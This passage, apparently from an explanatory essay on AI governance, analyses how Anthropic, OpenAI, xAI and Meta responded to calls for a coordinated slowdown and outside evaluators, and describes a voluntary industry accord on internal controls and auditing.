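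Anthropic promised to admit the evaluators whatever its competitors did. ANI reported that Sam Altman agreed on the need to "pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too, while Musk, who runs xAI, posted "Dario is right". But *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg implied the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down, since Meta had already delayed a model voluntarily.

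These are roughly the moves to expect from companies in a game of trust. None of them wants to slow down alone, so each says publicly that it would slow down if the others did, and evaluators could let them check on one another. Anthropic and OpenAI may also have a less flattering motive, because they were ahead and would stay ahead if everybody slowed down equally. That explanation fits Musk less well, because xAI was behind. But companies can say they favour a slowdown without giving anything up, and admitting evaluators doesn't commit any of them to a slower pace. Antitrust law could also make it risky for American competitors to agree on a pace without the government's approval.

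The government didn't give it. Trump had dismissed the idea the day after Amodei's essay appeared, and by the end of the month he was promising never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press. On 29 September he signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, and those measures concern how companies supervise their AI rather than how fast they build it. The talks that Washington and Beijing had agreed to hold a few days earlier could eventually build some of the trust that a joint slowdown would need.
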